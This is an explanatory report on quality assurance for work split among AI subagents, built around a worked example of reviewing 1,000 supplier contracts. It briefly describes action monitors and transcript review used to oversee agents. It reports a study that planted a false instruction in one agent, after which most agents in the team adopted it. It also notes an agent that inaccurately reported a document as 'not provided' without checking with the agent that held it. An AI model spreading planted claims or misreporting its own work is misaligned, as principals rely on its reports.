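# Quality assurance for work delegated to many short-lived AI subagents

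## How work is handed to AI subagents and back

An AI subagent is a language model that another AI system starts to do one piece of a larger job. It has instructions and tools, which let it open files, search or run code. It sends back an answer and then ends. The system that splits the job, starts the subagents and combines their answers is called the orchestrator, and the person or organisation it does the job for is the principal. Quality assurance means keeping errors out of the combined result and catching any that get in before the principal relies on them.

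Delegation to subagents has only recently become an everyday product feature. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the approach. By August of that year Anthropic was documenting subagents as a feature of Claude Code, its coding agent. Each subagent had its own instructions, tools and context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. By March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) saw wide support for the pattern across coding agents. OpenAI now has a setting, Ultra, at which ChatGPT may hand suitable work to subagents on its own initiative, so a principal can receive delegated work without having decided to delegate.

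Figures on how much work runs this way are scarce. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's September 2026 statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. That count covers agents started by people and, presumably, some started by other agents. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month. A second system later reads transcripts (the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results). It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human. These checks are meant to stop dangerous behaviour and would not catch an ordinary error such as a wrong date in a table.

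There is less evidence about practice outside the company. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions by their main activity, one of the nine categories was "orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines", so this is at least an ordinary use of the product.

### One job from request to result

A hypothetical company has 1,000 supplier contracts. Its purchasing manager wants to know when each one renews and how much notice the company must give to end it. She asks an AI system to find this information and gives it access to the folder of contracts.

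That system becomes the orchestrator. It lists the files, divides them into 50 batches of 20 and starts 50 subagents, one per batch. Each subagent gets a brief, the written instructions and background for its piece of the work. Here the instructions are to read the 20 files, record the renewal date and notice period, and return one row per contract.

Subagent 12 begins with a tool call, in which the model writes a request to open the first file. The software around the model opens the file and adds the contract's text to the subagent's context window. The renewal clause sets an initial term of three years from the "Effective Date", with automatic renewal after that. The Effective Date is on the cover page, so the subagent has to go back for it, add three years and write down the result. It then turns to the notice clause, and after that to the other 19 contracts. At the end it sends a report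 with 20 rows and a line or two on what it did ("all 20 contracts reviewed, two have no renewal clause").

Lan and colleagues, who built a system of this kind for web research, describe the exchange formally, with *b* as the brief and *r* as the report. The subagent's run starts with *b*, repeats a cycle of reasoning, tool call and tool result, and ends with *r*. The run depends on *b* alone, with no access to the orchestrator's history. When the run ends, only *r* is added to the orchestrator's own record. The steps in between are left out, including the one where subagent 12 mistook the signing date for the Effective Date.

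Products differ in how much context a subagent starts with. According to Anthropic's Claude Code manual page, *Create custom subagents*, most Claude Code subagents also receive the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, receive neither. An ordinary subagent never receives the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. If the purchasing manager mentioned in passing that contracts with the Danish subsidiary don't count, the 50 subagents will have that information only if the orchestrator wrote it into their briefs.

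The orchestrator merges the 50 reports into one table of 1,000 rows with a covering summary. Current models are worse at this step than at the earlier ones. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems. A language model scored how well each one split the job, set up the subagents and combined their results, and combining consistently scored lowest. One of the tasks resembles the contracts job: subagents look up facts on the web, and the orchestrator fills in a single table. GPT-5.4 did best on it, with an accuracy score of 38.67. That score reflects failed lookups as well as failed merging, and searching the open web is harder than reading a supplied file, so it doesn't predict accuracy on the contracts job and is less useful here than the gap between the three skills.

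Software faults can also corrupt the handover. Before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, a subagent that hit a usage limit or a repeated server error could return the error message as its findings. Before version 2.1.211, the orchestrator sometimes reported results for a subagent that was still running. Anthropic has fixed both faults. A server error can still cut a subagent off partway, in which case the orchestrator receives the partial output and a note saying that it is incomplete. In the contracts job, the orchestrator would receive 13 rows and a note, and the table would be seven rows short unless it acted on the note.

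### Why anyone splits the job

The contracts do not fit into one context window. Models measure text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and if an average contract runs to 3,000 tokens, the folder holds 3 million. Lan and colleagues gave their main agent a window of 128,000 tokens and each subagent 64,000. A batch of 20 such contracts takes up 60,000 tokens, nearly filling a subagent's window, while the subagent's report might take up only 600. Fifty reports would total 30,000 tokens, which fits in the main agent's window.

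A larger context window would ease the problem but not remove it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Codex, warns of "context pollution", where noisy intermediate output buries useful information, and "context rot", where a session becomes less reliable as that output builds up. Subagents keep this output out of the main conversation.

Subagents can also overrun their context windows, though on a smaller scale. When an agent in Lan and colleagues' system did so, the software went back one round and forced it to answer with what it had. Claude Code instead compacts the conversation, replacing the earlier text with a shorter version. The sample log entry in Anthropic's manual page records a compaction at 167,189 tokens. In the contracts job, a forced answer would leave the last contracts of the batch unread. After a compaction, the subagent can read the remaining contracts,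 but it may no longer have the exact wording of the first one.

Speed is the second reason. If a batch takes ten minutes, a single worker needs more than eight hours for all 50, while 50 workers running at once need ten minutes. In practice, the software limits how many can run at once. The configuration page of OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default limit of six open agent threads in Codex. Six subagents would process the contracts in nine rounds, which takes an hour and a half. Codex also has a batch tool that runs workers on the entries of a spreadsheet file, with a time limit for each worker, which is close to what the purchasing manager needs. Running more workers at once does not reliably make a job faster. Gao and colleagues divided the time each job would have taken in sequence by the time it did take. Kimi-k2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but Gemini-3-flash, which ran a moderate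 number, saved the most time. They attribute the difference to waiting and repeated work.

Delegation also lets users separate roles. A subagent that only reads needs no permission to change anything, and a cheaper model can do simple work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents as reviewers, since a fresh one does not inherit the assumptions built up in the main conversation. The guide advises against subagents for small tasks, for steps that each need the full output of the previous one, and for having two subagents edit the same file. Each subagent uses the model and tools separately, so OpenAI tells users to expect a higher token count than for a comparable job done by one agent.

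### What ends with the subagent

Short-lived subagents have no memory of earlier jobs. If the company ran the same exercise last spring and a subagent found that one supplier's contracts put the notice period in an appendix, this year's subagents start without that knowledge. They also can't see one another's work, so subagents 12 and 13 may choose sensible but different ways to record contracts that renew every month, without either finding out. Once the reports are in, the subagent that could explain an odd row has stopped running.

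Each of these limits has exceptions in current products. A Claude Code user can give a type of subagent a memory folder that lasts from one session to the next. The user can also start a fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's guide says that subagents cannot talk to one another, but the manual page describes a newer feature that gives some subagents a list of the other named agents in the session and lets them send those agents messages. The list includes the agents' names but not their findings.

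The most important exception for quality is resuming. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can send a message to a finished subagent, which then continues with its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. Explore and Plan subagents run only once and can't be resumed. Ending and pausing differ less for a language model than for a person, because the model itself does not change while it works. Everything subagent 12 has picked up by its fourteenth contract is text in its context window, so if that text still exists, loading it again puts the subagent back where it was.

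Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a separate file and by default deletes it after 30 days. Until then, anyone can look up which files subagent 12 opened, what came back and what it wrote. If the purchasing manager finds a wrong date in the sixth week, the transcript may be gone, leaving only the table. Even a complete transcript records only what the model wrote or received, so it may show that a subagent found two possible dates and chose the first, but not why. If asked later, the subagent will give a reason, but that may not be why it chose the date.

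### Defects, and the checks that miss them

A table of 1,000 rows can go wrong in ways that need different checks. One possibility is that a subagent didn't do the work. Coverage is the share of the assigned material that an agent opened or read, so a subagent that opened 15 of its 20 contracts has a coverage of 75%, even if it reports having read them all. Coverage doesn't measure whether the rows are right. Many supplier contracts have a notice period of 90 days, so a subagent that fills in "90 days" without opening a file will often be correct. A subagent can also read every page and still get a row wrong, for example by adding three years to the wrong date.

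Subagents' results can also conflict when each is correct on its own. Suppose a framework agreement with one supplier is in batch 12 and the amendment that shortens its notice period is in batch 40. Both subagents copy their documents accurately, and the table now lists two notice periods for one relationship. Or one subagent records the last day of the current term and another records the first day of the next. Checking each row against its file won't reveal these conflicts, because every row matches.

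A defect is any error in the output. Suppose 2% of the records in the contracts job are wrong, which is 20 defects in 1,000 rows. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given report of 20 rows is clean is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so around 33 of the 50 reports would be clean and 17 would contain at least one error. But the same 2% could come from a single subagent that misread its brief and got all 20 rows wrong while the other 49 made no mistakes. Someone who checked a few reports would probably find a defect in the first case and probably miss them all in the second.

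If a check flags 15 of the 20 wrong rows, its detection rate, the share of real errors it catches, is 75%. The other five are escaped defects if they pass every other check too and reach the purchasing manager, who may miss a cancellation deadline because of one of them. The check's false alarm rate is the share of correct items it wrongly flags. At 5%, it flags 49 of the 980 correct rows. Whoever reviews the flagged rows therefore has 64 to go through, of which 15 are wrong. More than three quarters of that work is wasted, even though both rates sound respectable, because correct rows outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

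In a real job, nobody has the list of 20. To claim that a check catches 75% of errors, someone must test it on contracts whose right answers are already known by other means. The figure then applies to the remaining contracts only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested.

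## Deciding how far to split a job

In the contracts job, the orchestrator should expect 20 wrong rows whether it uses 10 subagents or 200, as long as each row has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between about 11 and 29 in 19 jobs out of 20, and the chance that the whole table is correct is roughly one in 600 million. For a 50% chance of a fully correct table, the error rate would have to drop to 0.07%, or one row in about 1,400.

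Splitting therefore improves accuracy only if it makes each row more likely to be right. It can do that by giving each subagent less to read, but it can also introduce errors, because information can go missing at every handover. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the pieces of the job need one another's results.

### Separate records and chains

In the contracts job, a wrong date for one supplier doesn't affect the other 999 rows. Suppose the purchasing manager instead asks what the company still owes under a single contract with 100 amendments, each of which adjusts the previous balance. A mistake at amendment 30 carries into every later balance. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a correct final figure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 98% per step, it is about 13%. By comparison, 100 separate records at 99% accuracy would contain one error on average.

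This calculation assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one. An agent that arrives at a negative balance may go back and find the mistake, so a real chain can do better. It can also do worse, because agents tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when this increase in mistakes makes splitting a chain worthwhile.

Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to the agent's context, and its chance of failing rises from about 1% per step at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. In a relay, a fresh agent takes over every five transactions with a 300-token summary, and each handover has about a 2% chance of ruining the job. Anchan and Sen chose these figures to be plausible and did not measure them. With these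 figures, a single agent would get through 20 transactions without an error 57% of the time, and a relay of four agents would do so 71% of the time. Over 100 transactions, the single agent would almost never succeed, while a relay of 20 would succeed 16% of the time. For a ledger of six or seven transactions, the handover would add more risk of failure than it removes.

They then tested the idea with one model on one ledger task. They measured how accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handover lost, and calculated that a relay of five-step agents should start to do better at 10 transactions. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the crossover point is still a prediction.

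Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that one agent should at least match a team with the same budget of thinking tokens, which are those a model spends reasoning before it answers. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. Their experiments with three model families, on questions that require linking several facts, are consistent with this. But they assume that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. When it doesn't, as in the ledger example, they predict that a team becomes competitive.

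Even a very long chain of steps can be split successfully if the agents can hand over its state exactly. Anchan and Sen cite Meyerson and colleagues, who solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each agent a single step and deciding each step by vote. The next agent needs only the position of the discs, but few office jobs have a state that is so easy to write down.

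### What Google and MIT measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- an independent team, where three agents work without contact and the software joins their answers without comparing them;
- a centralised team, where an orchestrator directs three subagents over up to five rounds;
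- a decentralised team, where three agents debate;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between subagents.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

Every arrangement had the same total number of iterations, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of such comparisons, classes this as approximate matching. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% would appear as +80.8%.

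| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office software | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
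| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but this obscures important differences between tasks. In the financial tasks, one subagent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, which took a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

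Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results and derived a widely quoted rule that extra agents bring falling returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in the two software benchmarks, but its statistical support is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The threshold comes from a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. That term's p-value is 0.004 in the simple analysis, but 0.105 in a stricter one that allows for similarity among results on the same benchmark. The conclusion cites a p-value of 0.004 from the stricter analysis, but that figure belongs to the single agent's score alone, which mainly reflects how easy the task is. The rule also has exceptions, such as the 5.6% gain by decentralised teams on WorkBench, where single agents already scored 62.9%.

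The rule also doesn't apply directly to the contracts job. An accuracy of 98% per record is far above 45%, but Kim and colleagues studied several agents cooperating on one problem. Here, each of the 50 subagents works on a separate problem and has no need to communicate with the others.

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues estimated these from the tokens in execution traces, their term for transcripts, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors can't be multiples of the task failure rate, because single agents fail 53.4% of tasks in the paper's summary of the arrangements, and 17 times that would be over 900%. The paper's task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is about 1.1 to 1.3. If the contracts job started from 20 wrong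 rows, the task-level factor would raise that to between 22 and 26, while using 17.2 by mistake would give 344. In a separate count of factual errors, teams that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer than single agents, and independent teams made 4.6% more.

The regression has modest predictive power, explaining about 37% of the variation in held-out results (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted for each one that the hybrid would be best.

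The main experiment is also getting old, because the makers of its newest models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025) have since released stronger ones. A team should add less when the single agent is better, but results from three newer models are mixed. The best team beat a single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Other comparisons that account for computation favour the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, including the one discussed above. When the single model could also answer several times or had a similar budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a team of a planner, an executor and a critic used two to three times as much computation as a single agent, and both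 scored 73.9%.

These results are a reason not to give several agents the same question and expect discussion to improve the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between agents can't add information if they all start with the same evidence. The contracts job differs because each subagent reads files that no other subagent has seen. But dividing the evidence creates a different problem when the answer depends on combining it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an open-weight model, agents that each held part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question scored below random guessing after debating the answer.

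### When agents edit the same document in turn

A document that passes through many agents can lose content at each step. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original ledger, so the researchers can count any difference in content as damage without needing an answer key. Ten such round trips make 20 edits. Each edit ran in a new session with no memory of the others, as it would in a relay of subagents.

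The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains, including Python code, recipes and music notation. Each document was a few thousand tokens long and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the task didn't need. For each domain, the researchers wrote software that compared the content before and after editing and ignored harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and 50% across all 19.

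The damage built up unevenly. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip and 72% at the end. If it had lost the same share every time, it would have ended with 56%. About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost at least ten points, and 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such round trips. A few sound results from a relay are therefore weak evidence about the next one. The strongest models also tended to alter content more than delete it, so a check that only counts rows would miss much of the damage.

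GPT-5.4 kept 91% of 1,000-token documents but 60% of 10,000-token documents, which favours splitting a job into small pieces. But GPT-5.2 did worse at splitting, merging or reclassifying a whole document than at making local changes, and an orchestrator has to split and merge in every job. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools to edit files and run code lost another 6 points on average.

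Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the limits of the company's study. The study was a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a simple set of tools that does not represent production systems. It measured whether content survived, not whether the edits completed the user's task. The reported loss was 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. Production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, according to the note, but it does not quantify the reduction.

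The 25% figure does not apply to the contracts job, where each subagent reads the original files and rewrites nothing. It becomes relevant if several agents then edit the finished table in turn, with one converting the dates, another regrouping the rows by department and a third merging in spending data. The orchestrator can avoid these successive edits by producing each version from the original table.

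### How one agent's error reaches the others

An error can also spread when one agent takes another's claim as its starting point. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a team. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the error if it repeated or relied on the statement rather than rejecting it. In five of the six widely used agent-team software frameworks they tested, every agent adopted the error, including in some teams that had a reviewer or a quality-assurance role.

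They model the spread much like that of an infectious disease. In each round, every agent that has adopted the error has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that reads three such sources adopts the error with probability 1 − (1 − β)³. For a decentralised team they estimated β at 0.37, which makes the probability 75%. A second parameter, δ, covers everything that makes an agent drop the error, such as self-correction. Their estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never dropped it. A small error grows at first if β, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, is greater than δ. With δ so close to zero, even a loosely connected team can meet this condition.

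In teams with an orchestrator, where an error started made the most difference to how far it spread. An error that started with the orchestrator reached every agent. When it started with one worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in the CrewAI framework and 9.7% in LangGraph. The same applies to the contracts job. If subagent 12 mistakes the signing date for the Effective Date, the error stays in its own rows, because the other subagents never see them. If the orchestrator writes in the brief that terms run from the signing date, all 50 subagents receive the mistake.

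Xie and colleagues planted their error in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow, so an ordinary misreading in a report may spread less easily. They also found that a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated output, and a correction at step 6 after 3.9. This measure shows how much work someone may have to redo, but it doesn't show that agents resist correction, because it rises with delay almost by definition. In the contracts job, reading the brief before the 50 subagents start takes far less work than rerunning them.

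### One agent, a few or many

A single agent is better when each step needs the full result of the previous one and the material fits comfortably in one context window. The contract with 100 amendments is such a job if the amendments are short. If they are too long for one window, the fallback is a relay of agents, with handovers at points where a short note can record the balance exactly. Each new agent should also have access to the original documents so that it doesn't rely on the note alone.

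A few agents suit a job with several lines of enquiry that someone has to weigh together. If the job is to decide whether to keep a supplier, for example, one subagent could read the contract, another the delivery records and a third competitors' prices. This resembles the financial tasks on which teams did best in the study by Kim and colleagues. In its tests of teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

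Splitting a job among many agents works well when it is a long list of independent items, and each answer is short and easy to check against its source. Most of the 1,000 contracts fit this description. But some documents only make sense together, such as a framework agreement and its amendments, and the orchestrator should put these in the same batch even if that makes the batches uneven.

The choice of batch size then depends on how many tokens the extra briefs add. A batch of 20 nearly fills a subagent's context window, and the evidence on long contexts suggests using smaller batches. Batches of ten require 50 more briefs. At 500 tokens each, these add 25,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 3 million in the contracts themselves. With one contract per subagent, the extra briefs would add about 16%, and 1,000 subagents would each have to interpret the same instructions.

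A trial on contracts with known answers can show whether smaller batches reduce errors, but only if the difference is large. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 2% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 130 records for each batch size. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,100 for each, more contracts than the company has.

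## Writing instructions that keep separate subagents consistent

Suppose the company keeps to 50 batches of 20. The contracts state notice periods differently, such as "six weeks", "90 days" or "30 business days", so the orchestrator's brief requires the notice period as a number of days, but it doesn't specify calendar days or working days. Of the 50 subagents, 35 count calendar days and 15 count working days. For a contract with six weeks' notice, the table will contain either 42 or 30, depending on which subagent read the contract.

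Both numbers are correct and no subagent misread a contract, yet 300 of the 1,000 rows are in a different unit from the rest. Ordinary mistakes, at a rate of 2%, affect only 20 rows. If the purchasing manager compares two rows at random, there is a 42% chance that their units differ. If she takes the 30 to mean calendar days, she may send the cancellation 12 days too late.

The subagents are unlikely to agree by luck. If each one independently has a 30% chance of counting working days, the chance that they all choose the same unit is 58% with two subagents, 17% with five, 3% with ten, and about one in 56 million with 50. Copies of one model may well agree more often than this, but they may agree on the wrong unit.

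### Fixing the convention

Adding one sentence to the brief prevents the split: "Give notice in calendar days, counting a week as seven." All 50 subagents then use the same unit. But if the purchasing manager plans in working days, all 1,000 records will be wrong in the same way.

A fixed convention makes the table consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose she wants calendar days. Without a convention, 300 of the 1,000 rows are in the wrong unit. If the orchestrator guesses the convention and has the same 30% chance of choosing working days, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 rows are wrong, so the expected number of wrong rows is still 300. To do better, the orchestrator has to ask her one question about which unit she wants.

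Even so, an error is easier to find and fix when every row has it. Checking any one row reveals it, and one conversion corrects the whole column. In the mixed table, an entry of 30 might mean 30 calendar days or 30 business days, which is six weeks, and someone has to reopen the contract to find out.

Some wrong conventions are harder to reverse. If every subagent calculates renewal dates from the signing date instead of the Effective Date and returns only the results, someone has to go through the contracts again to find the Effective Dates. The orchestrator can guard against this by asking subagents to quote the contract's wording next to each converted value.

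### What a subagent cannot work out for itself

Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that an agent can be sure of acting correctly if and only if at least one action is right in every situation consistent with what the agent can see. Otherwise, no amount of reasoning can guarantee a correct choice. If *k* such situations each need a different action, even an agent that chooses at random succeeds at most 1/*k* of the time in the worst case.

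Nothing in subagent 12's brief or contracts shows whether the purchasing manager wants calendar days or working days, so if it must return a single number, it has to guess. An answer of "42 calendar days (30 working days)" would be right in either case. The orchestrator can therefore either specify which kind of day to count or allow an answer that covers both.

The 50 subagents could make the table consistent by agreeing on a unit, but they couldn't discover which unit she wants through more discussion, because they can only share evidence they already have.

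Heng tested this on 40 tasks with the language model gpt-6-sol. In each task, three teams had repeatedly changed, reverted and restored one shared setting, and the model had to name the current version from a log of 60 events. When Heng hid the last event, three answers fitted the log equally well. The model got between 12 and 17 tasks right, depending on how much reasoning it did. A planner working with a verifier got 13 right. When Heng added one sentence naming the current version, the model got all 40 right.

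The low scores were inevitable because Heng built the tasks so that nobody could do better than guess. How the models handled the missing information is more informative. The confidence that gpt-6-sol reported fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so it detected that something was missing. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed in 76 of 80 tasks that the hidden event had changed nothing, and it was wrong every time. If a cheap model fills gaps in a brief this way, all 50 subagents could make the same wrong assumption, and checking the table for consistency would not reveal the error.

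Sharing information is also not enough to keep a total within a limit. Suppose the company's lawyer has time to look at 100 unclear contracts. Each of 50 subagents might reasonably flag three, for a total of 150. In another of Heng's experiments, a team of three agents had a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. Teams stayed within the limit when the software refused the 21st command or when each agent had its own quota.

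Five runs per arrangement are too few to show how often teams overspend, but the difference between five violations and none is unlikely to be chance. A quota of two flags per subagent would limit the demand on the lawyer's time, but a subagent with five unclear contracts could flag only two, even if another subagent had none to flag. It would be better for the orchestrator to collect all the candidates and choose 100.

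Results can also agree in pairs but conflict as a set. Suppose one subagent matches "Hansen A/S" in the contracts folder to "Hansen Group" in the accounts. A second matches "Hansen Group" to "Hansen Marine" in the purchasing system, and a third matches "Hansen Marine" to "Hansen Shipping", which the contracts folder lists as a separate supplier from "Hansen A/S". Each match looks plausible, but together they merge two suppliers into one.

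Heng tested gpt-6-sol on 40 tasks with possible conflicts of this kind, using terms from different vocabularies instead of company names. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no conflicts. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, conflicts remained in nine tasks, and checking each pair separately caught none of them. Checking the whole network found all nine, but the agents removed 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

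Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, a result that Heng takes from database theory. The overlaps form a tree when every subagent shares decisions only with the orchestrator. They also form a tree in the contracts job, as long as no batch depends on a document in another batch.

### What studies of failed teams found

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the classification of failures that later studies usually start from. Six expert annotators analyzed 150 transcripts and developed the categories from what they found. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used the resulting list of 14 failure modes to label 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks.

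System design, which includes poor specification of the task, accounts for about 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, and faulty or missing verification for 23.5%. Some sources, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still use an older set of shares (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%). Both sets are shares of observed failures, not the probability that a job will fail. One of the 14 modes is failing to ask for clarification, and all 50 subagents made this mistake when their brief asked for "days".

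Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. With better prompts and role descriptions, ChatDev, a simulated software company, completed 34.4% of its programming tasks, up from 25.0%. A new arrangement of the agents brought it to 40.6%, so it still failed most of its tasks. AG2, which solved mathematics problems, improved from 84.75% to 89.75% with better prompts, but only to 85.5% with a new arrangement. Many of the transcripts come from GPT-4o and other older models, so current systems may fail in different proportions.

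In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched 242 transcripts with the broad label "misalignment", nearly all from one framework, for clear cases of one agent failing to take account of what another knew or intended. They found 39. In one, a coding agent wrote clock times in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23, and the testing agent tested the schedule without checking the format. The count of 39 is probably too low, because they kept only cases where there was an unambiguous better action.

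Two studies from October 2026 cover other kinds of team. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models, which anyone can download. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates and reached agreement badly in 83.4%. Of 500 sampled successful debates, 91.2% also contained errors, but only 37% contained a failure to recover.

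Subagents with separate contracts don't debate, so these percentages don't transfer to the contracts job, but the comparison of remedies is more useful. On questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents look up source text through retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. This is a reason to fill a brief with facts instead of a job title, because "You are an experienced contracts lawyer" doesn't specify which unit to use.

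*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could look up who else was available, but often contacted nobody. Whether they did depended mainly on whether the task's wording named the documents that others held. One agent reported that an expert report was "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that had it.

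Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements when passing on instructions. In other runs, two parties filed conflicting records of the same matter. Some successful agents avoided this by confirming the exact terms with each other before filing. The study identifies 20 failure modes but doesn't estimate how common they are. Its agents also had separate principals, which gave them reasons to withhold information. The 50 subagents don't have those reasons, but they are just as isolated. If an amendment might be in another batch, the orchestrator should say so in the brief and ask for a list of any documents that a contract refers to but the batch lacks.

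### What belongs in a brief

A brief for the contracts job could look like this.

| Part | Text for the contracts job |
|---|---|
| Goal | The purchasing manager will use the table to cancel contracts in time. |
| Scope | Read the 20 files listed. Skip contracts with the Danish subsidiary. Do not change any files. |
| Established facts | Some suppliers put the notice period in an appendix. The Effective Date is often on the cover page. |
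| Conventions | Give notice in calendar days. The renewal date is the first day of the next term. |
| Output format | Return one row per contract, with the file name, both answers, and the wording and page number behind each answer. |
| Acceptance criteria | Every listed file has a row, and every answer has a quotation that supports it. |
| Permission to stop | If you cannot settle an answer, write "unresolved" and state what you looked for and where. |

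Lan and colleagues report that web research subagents given only a task instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent had already confirmed. Their system therefore requires the main agent to write as if to a new collaborator, explaining why the subtask matters, what is already known, what remains uncertain and which approaches have failed.

They present this as a lesson from designing the system and don't report a test of full briefs against thin ones. Their trained model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, while the model they started from scored 43.4 without context management. That gain combines the effects of training, delegation and context management, so we can't tell from it how much the briefs contributed.

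A stated goal helps subagents handle cases that the conventions don't cover. Suppose a contract requires 60 days' notice in one clause and 90 in another. A subagent told that the table will be used to cancel contracts can record 90, since early notice is usually safer, and mention the conflict. Without the goal, it has no reason to prefer either figure.

Established facts need more care, because a mistake like the one about the signing date affects all 50 batches. The orchestrator should include the source of each fact and keep confirmed facts separate from guesses. "Last year's table lists 90 days for this supplier" is safer than "this supplier's notice period is 90 days", because the subagent can see what to check.

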